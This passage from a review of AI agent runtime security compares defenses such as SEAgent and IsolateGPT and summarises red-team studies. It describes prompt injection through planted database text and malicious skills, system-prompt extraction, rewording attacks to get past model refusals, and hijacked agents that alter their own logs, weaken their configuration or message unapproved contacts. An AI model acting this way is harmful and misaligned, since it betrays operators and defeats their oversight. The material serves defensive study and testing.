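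Ji and colleagues later tested IsolateGPT and got much less favorable results than those early ones. The table compares IsolateGPT with an unprotected agent and with their own system, SEAgent. All the figures except those for attacks come from API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks.

| | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
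| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Harmless two-tool tasks flagged as attacks | n/a | 18.3% | 0% |
| Average time, two-tool tasks | 10.4 s | 34.1 s | 11.2 s |

Ji and colleagues also found a weakness in the hub, which directs the apps and is itself controlled by a language model. The apps were isolated from one another, but the hub still read untrusted text. When the researchers planted instructions in a database that the hub read, 43% to 55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm.

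### SEAgent and the path of a request

SEAgent makes its decisions with fixed rules instead. It records each request as a graph, with an arrow for every message between agents, tool call and result. Each agent, tool and database also has labels, such as whether its content is verified and how sensitive its actions are. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with its policies. One of them is, in plain notation:

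Refuse if agent A → … → tool B, where A is unverified and B is more than slightly sensitive

In the smart-lock attack, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The search agent is unverified and unlocking a door is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call regardless of how the search agent words its request or how many trusted agents pass it on.

SEAgent handles memory in a similar way. It clears the agents' contexts after each round and stores past requests and tool results with their origins. When a later request needs an old entry, SEAgent restores the entry's place in the graph, so the policies apply to it as they did the first time. This lowered the average share of correct tool calls on API-Bank's original multi-turn tasks to 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent.

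Ji and colleagues measured attacks and ordinary work on different benchmarks, so the table gives a 0% attack rate but not the number of AgentDojo tasks the policies would have blocked. One policy blocks any moderately sensitive write that follows unverified outside content. If an operator labeled the spreadsheet tool moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the invoice task itself.

Labels also require judgment. SEAgent's two false alarms in the single-round API-Bank test both involved Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest labeling it as trusted in real use. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could use it to get around the policy. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy covers, and it assumes that tools come from a trusted source, so it does not address malicious MCP servers.

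The evidence on cooperation between agents is more limited. The attack tests were case studies, and the researchers left the policies off when they measured ordinary multi-agent work because a language model was simulating the tools. The results therefore don't show how often the policies would interrupt legitimate cooperation.

Later systems have developed parts of both designs. AgentBound confines each MCP server in a container, PORTICO withdraws permissions after each subtask, and FORGE checks a history of influences much as SEAgent does. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against IsolateGPT, which is an exception to Rashidi's claim that researchers have never compared an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. The newer systems still lack such a comparison.

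### Whose rights should apply

An agent that serves several people can become a confused deputy without any injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs access for administrative work. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the problem arises when

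(user, database) ∉ R but (agent, database) ∈ R

The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's rights instead of its own. In a chain of agents, the runtime would attach the user's identity to the first request and keep it attached as agents pass the work on. A tool would run only if the user and every agent in the chain had the necessary right, so delegating a task could never add permissions.

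This rule needs exceptions. Hardy's compiler, for example, had to write statistics to a file that its users couldn't access, and an agent may similarly need to write to an audit log. The runtime can make such writes itself, through a separate component that accepts no file names from the agent.

The rule also doesn't protect users from attacks on their own agents. The person who started the web search had permission to unlock the front door, and the bookkeeper has permission to open the payroll. Checking only their permissions would allow both actions, so the runtime also has to check whose text may have led to each request.

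## What tests of complete runtimes have found

Most tests in earlier sections examined one defense at a time. But an operator has to choose a whole runtime, and one with a good sandbox may also have a gateway that trusts the wrong people. Researchers have evaluated whole runtimes by attacking running copies and by searching their source code for flaws.

### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues attacked four runtimes, each the most popular project of its kind on GitHub. They chose OpenClaw from the full-featured assistants, IronClaw from the security-focused rewrites, Nanobot from the deliberately small runtimes, and NemoClaw from the secure wrappers around an existing agent. The researchers kept the recommended default settings where they could, because ordinary users are likely to run those. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but they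 turned it on, as the project's documentation recommends.

The researchers ran each runtime in its own virtual machine and reset the machine to a clean snapshot before every run so that one attack couldn't affect the next. They detected successful attacks with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done. The monitor followed the agent and any processes and containers it started, watching for the event the attacker wanted, such as a write to a protected file. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three attempts.

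In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attack comes from someone allowed to message the agent, and in the other five it comes from a malicious skill. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding those ruled out by a runtime's missing features or other constraints.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
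| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Control of messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's low number of failures partly to its focus on security and partly to its smaller set of features. Nanobot had the same number of failures, although more of the attacks applied to it. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and it might have had up to five more failures in that setting.

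Two attacks worked on all four runtimes. When two people, such as a bookkeeper and a payroll manager, shared an agent, either could obtain a secret that the other had told it. The agents also sent messages to people they had no reason to contact, although their designers had built them only to reply. None of the runtimes had any protection against either attack. A runtime would need to give each user a separate session history and tool workspace to prevent the first, and check recipients outside the model to prevent the second.

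A bookkeeper who is the only person using her agent still has reason to worry about unauthorized messages, because a hijacked agent could send her files to a stranger.

OpenClaw's security audit, which is supposed to spot dangerous code in skills, recognized one way of writing a dangerous function call but missed equivalent ones. OpenClaw's command filter had the same weakness.

### What full and partial sandboxing achieved

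The five sandbox tests show how much depends on the details.

| The attacker tried to | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the runtime's own code | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Obtain the system prompt | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Read secrets in the agent's environment | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read credentials stored on the host | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
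| Change the configuration to weaken security | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, so nothing stopped these attacks. IronClaw blocked four of the five but left its configuration open to change. This gap is serious because the configuration can switch off other protections. Pirch and colleagues say that small mistakes were enough to cause this failure and the leak of NemoClaw's system prompt.

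They rate NemoClaw's sandbox as the only complete one of the four because it encloses the whole agent. But Nanobot's partial sandbox did better in these tests. NemoClaw failed all five tests of separation between users, skills and memory because it runs OpenClaw unmodified inside its sandbox.

For 10 of the 16 attacks, at least one of the four runtimes had a defense that worked. This supports the researchers' argument that combining existing mechanisms would improve security without new research. The other six attacks succeeded on every runtime where the researchers could test them.

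### How much the model mattered

Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5-122B, a model with downloadable weights. They repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models to check whether the choice of model explained the results.

| Successful attacks with | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
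| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

IronClaw's results barely changed from model to model, so its failures come mainly from the runtime. OpenClaw's results depended heavily on the model, and with GPT-5.5 it failed fewer tests than IronClaw. The comparison isn't entirely fair to IronClaw, because the researchers reworded at least one attack on it to overcome a refusal but, to save money, did little of this for OpenClaw.

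The researchers conclude that the model has little effect on a substantial part of the attacks. This is true but understates the change in OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 prevented 11 attacks that the runtime had allowed. Operators who rely on such refusals could lose this protection if they switch models or an attacker finds better wording. In one IronClaw test, the runtime let GPT-5.5 look up another user's secret, which the model then returned with parts blacked out.

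*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026) tested three runtimes with each of five models. Of the 15 combinations, NemoClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 20.2%. NemoClaw and OpenClaw, each with GPT-5.4, tied for the highest, 69.7%, so NemoClaw's additions to OpenClaw made no difference to the overall rate with that model. A runtime's security score therefore means little unless the model is also reported.

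The May study has other limits. It counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 30% chance of working each time would count as successful in about 66% of tests, and one with a 10% chance would look blocked in about 73%. The results therefore show which attacks can work, but not how often. Pirch and colleagues also used only one chat platform per runtime and left out attacks that combine several steps, so a blocked attack might succeed by another route. They tested versions from around April, which the developers may have changed since. They also didn't measure how well the agents did ordinary work, so a runtime that refused every request would have passed all 16 tests.

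### Two other evaluations

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. The 205 test cases covered 13 categories of attack, from gathering information about a network to destroying data. Overall attack success rates ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw.

Many of these cases test whether the agent refuses a suspicious request. Requests to inspect the machine or its network succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, but an administrator might make the same requests for good reasons. An agent that listed the network settings of its own sandbox was counted as failing, even though this doesn't necessarily put anything outside the sandbox at risk.

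The products mostly ran different models, so the ranking doesn't show which has the safest runtime. When OpenClaw and KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's version of it, both ran Kimi K2.5, 50 of the 205 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw. KimiClaw was much worse at preventing movement to other machines on the network (8 of 12 attacks succeeded, compared with 1 of 12), but it blocked all 15 attempts to send data out, while OpenClaw allowed three. In this test, changing the model made less difference than changing the product. Replacing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw reduced the number of successful attacks from 50 to 40.

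*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent designs using the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 91 research questions, with attacks introduced gradually over long conversations. It counted a "security break" when an agent used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone without authority, stored a corrupted goal or gave a wrong answer because of injected text. Average break rates ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Turning off long-term memory in two of the designs reduced some kinds of break by up to 35%.

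Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives a rate below 0.20 for direct prompt injection, but a table labels all eight designs as exposed to it, a label that requires a rate of at least 0.30. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that designs differ even when they use the same model.

| | Four runtimes | OpenClaw and five products | Eight agent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
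| Model | Same for all in the main test | Mostly different | Same for all |
| Attacker | An approved contact or a malicious skill | Mostly the person giving instructions | Anyone who supplies text the agent reads |
| Evidence of success | An event that the kernel monitor detects | The agent carries out the request | A recorded action or answer that breaks a rule |
| Attacks | 16 scenarios | 205 cases | 14 types over long conversations |

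Because of these differences, percentages can't be compared across the studies. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests in one study and about a fifth of the cases in another, but the first used a cooperative model and counted the best of several attempts. OpenClaw is the only runtime in both studies, and Puppala and colleagues say their results don't rank particular implementations. Comparisons within a study are sound where the model stays the same, and they all show that the software around the model affects security.

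The way a runtime combines several agents is one such influence. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, found a 24% chance of compromise with one agent and 86% with seven, when the system acted on a proposal from any of them. Seven independent agents would give almost the same figure:

1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷ ≈ 85%

Adding policy checks and filters reduced the probability of compromise by only 10 percentage points. Requiring a majority of agents to agree would help more if the agents failed independently, but text that compromises one copy of a model will often compromise the others. Checking the proposed action itself, whichever agent proposed it, is more dependable.

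### Searching the source code

Attacking a running copy of a runtime can show that a protection fails, but it can't test code that doesn't run during the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding dangerous patterns in a runtime's source code. They used the existing analyzers Semgrep, which compares code with written patterns, and CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that people can query.

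The researchers collected 446 OpenClaw advisories for which they could recover the vulnerable code. They wrote their rules from the 229 published before April 1, 2026, then tested them once on the 217 published later. Recall is the share of known flaws that a tool detects:

recall = flaws detected / all known flaws

| | With standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
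| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules mostly target ordinary web applications, which don't load skills or build prompts. ClawAudit's recall was similar on the earlier and later advisories, so its rules weren't simply fitted to the examples.

These figures probably overstate how precisely the rules locate a flaw. ClawAudit got credit for an advisory if it raised an alarm anywhere in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. In OpenClaw's current code, the Semgrep version raised 3,473 alarms across 16,433 files, or about one for every five files, so some of the matches may be coincidental.

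Most of the alarms that Zhang and colleagues checked were false. In a sample of 25 from each analyzer, three (12%) were real examples of a dangerous pattern. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all the Semgrep results would take about 580 hours. The samples were small and had only one reviewer, but they suggest starting with alarms from narrow rules. Those rules produced all six real examples, while the rules that raised the most alarms produced none.

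Recall also depended on the kind of flaw. This table covers all 446 advisories, including those the researchers used to write the rules.

| Flaw | Advisories | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link to a file outside the permitted folder | 15 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Acting on a check that is out of date | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Building a path that leaves the permitted folder | 31 | 83.9% | 80.6% |
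| Letting the caller choose someone else's resource | 10 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Leaving an entry off a denylist | 16 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The rules work best when vulnerable code follows a recognizable pattern, such as opening a path without first checking where it leads, and poorly when the flaw depends on what the developers intended. For example, a tool can't tell that a denylist is missing an entry unless it has a separate description of what the list should contain. Secrets that leak through logs and error messages are similarly difficult to detect because the tool has to be told which text is secret.

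Many design flaws come from mistaken assumptions in code that can look correct. For example, code may check a sender's display name against an approved list, and a rule can flag this only if the rule's author already knows that users can change their names on that platform. ClawAudit can find more copies of a known mistake, which is useful when 15 adapters may share it, but someone must still examine the design to find a new mistaken assumption. The researchers suggest inferring a runtime's intended policy from its existing checks and past fixes, then looking for code that departs from it. They tested ClawAudit only on OpenClaw, so its performance on other runtimes is unknown.

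### Which claims an operator can test

A claim is testable if violating it would cause an event observable from outside the agent. An operator can test the following claims on a spare machine with dummy data.

| Claim | A test that could disprove it |
|---|---|
| Tools can't read files outside the project | Put a dummy file outside it and ask for its contents through every tool that reads files |
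| Users can't see each other's data | Give the agent a dummy secret from one account and ask for it from another |
| The agent contacts only approved people | Ask it to message an unlisted test account |
| The agent can't alter its own logs | Ask it to delete an entry, then check the stored file |

Each test should run on a fresh installation with the settings the operator plans to use, and again after updates. Using a model that rarely refuses requests helps show what the runtime itself prevents, because if the model refuses, the runtime's check goes untested.

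A claim that an agent "resists prompt injection" is much harder to test. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%. Even this limit applies only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and a capable attacker will look for ones that don't.

Testing a defense only against its authors' own attacks proves little, because they know what their system blocks and may not think of a way around it. None of the isolation and access-control papers that Rashidi reviewed retested its defense against the bypasses that Chen and Lin found for real denylists, although those would serve as a ready-made test set.

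Contests give outsiders a reason to look for flaws that others missed. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, entrants had to attack coding agents during ordinary use, through material such as a webpage or a project. The organizers excluded attacks that only changed the model's text output and attacks that needed an unsafe mode. According to Rashidi, participants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, while several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about. A contest can't show that a runtime is secure, but the failures it finds are harder to dismiss as artificial.

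An operator also needs to know which protections were active in a test. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of 450 cases, runs agents unattended, so it bypasses their approval prompts and Codex's sandbox. Its disposable containers protect the researchers' machines. The results can help an operator compare how agents behave without those protections, but they don't measure how well Codex's sandbox works.

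### Why isolation and permissions rarely meet in one test

Apart from the test of SEAgent against IsolateGPT, no paper in Rashidi's review compares an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. An operator therefore can't tell from these papers whether a stricter sandbox or better permission rules would prevent more harm, or how much protection each would add to the other.

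The reason is probably partly practical. Many benchmarks for permission systems use simulated mailboxes and bank accounts, so a sandbox has no real files or network to protect. Benchmarks for sandboxes often start with hostile code already running, with no tool calls for a permission system to check. Adapting someone else's defense also takes work, and doing it carelessly can make the defense seem less effective than it is.

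*SecureClaw* (2026) reduces these problems by comparing several existing defenses in a common test setup, with their original code changed only as needed to connect it. The researchers were also testing their own system, so an independent repetition would be more convincing. A fuller comparison could use real virtual machines and a kernel monitor, as Pirch and colleagues did, and run every attack with no defense, with each kind of defense alone, and with both kinds together. It would also have to measure the effect on ordinary work, which both kinds of defense can block.

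### What official guidance asks for

Public agencies have started issuing advice even though no such comparisons exist yet. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The 30-page document is this group of countries' first guidance specifically about AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

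Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies advise organizations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks. According to Information Security Buzz, the agencies recommend familiar principles, such as least privilege and several layers of defense, and prioritize being able to recover and reverse actions over efficiency. By that standard, the invoice agent should prepare a payment for the bookkeeper to approve, even if it could make the payment itself.

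The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own guidance in May. The NCSC advises giving agents the minimum access for the shortest possible time and refers organizations to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. It considers an agent not ready for use if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

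On August 20, after several incidents in which models took unintended actions, the NCSC added interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and controlled access. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the advice also calls for logs, an emergency shutdown, and actions traceable to a particular system or user.

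Rashidi notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" and unlimited use of resources in its Top 10 for applications built on language models. NIST's draft concept paper on agent identity doesn't give operators a standard to test a runtime against.

This advice largely agrees with the design principles in earlier sections, but it can be hard to put into practice. An operator who keeps logs, as the NCSC advises, can still have no reliable record after an attack. In the May tests, an attacker could alter the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. Logs are useful as evidence only if they are stored where the agent can't change them, preferably on another machine.
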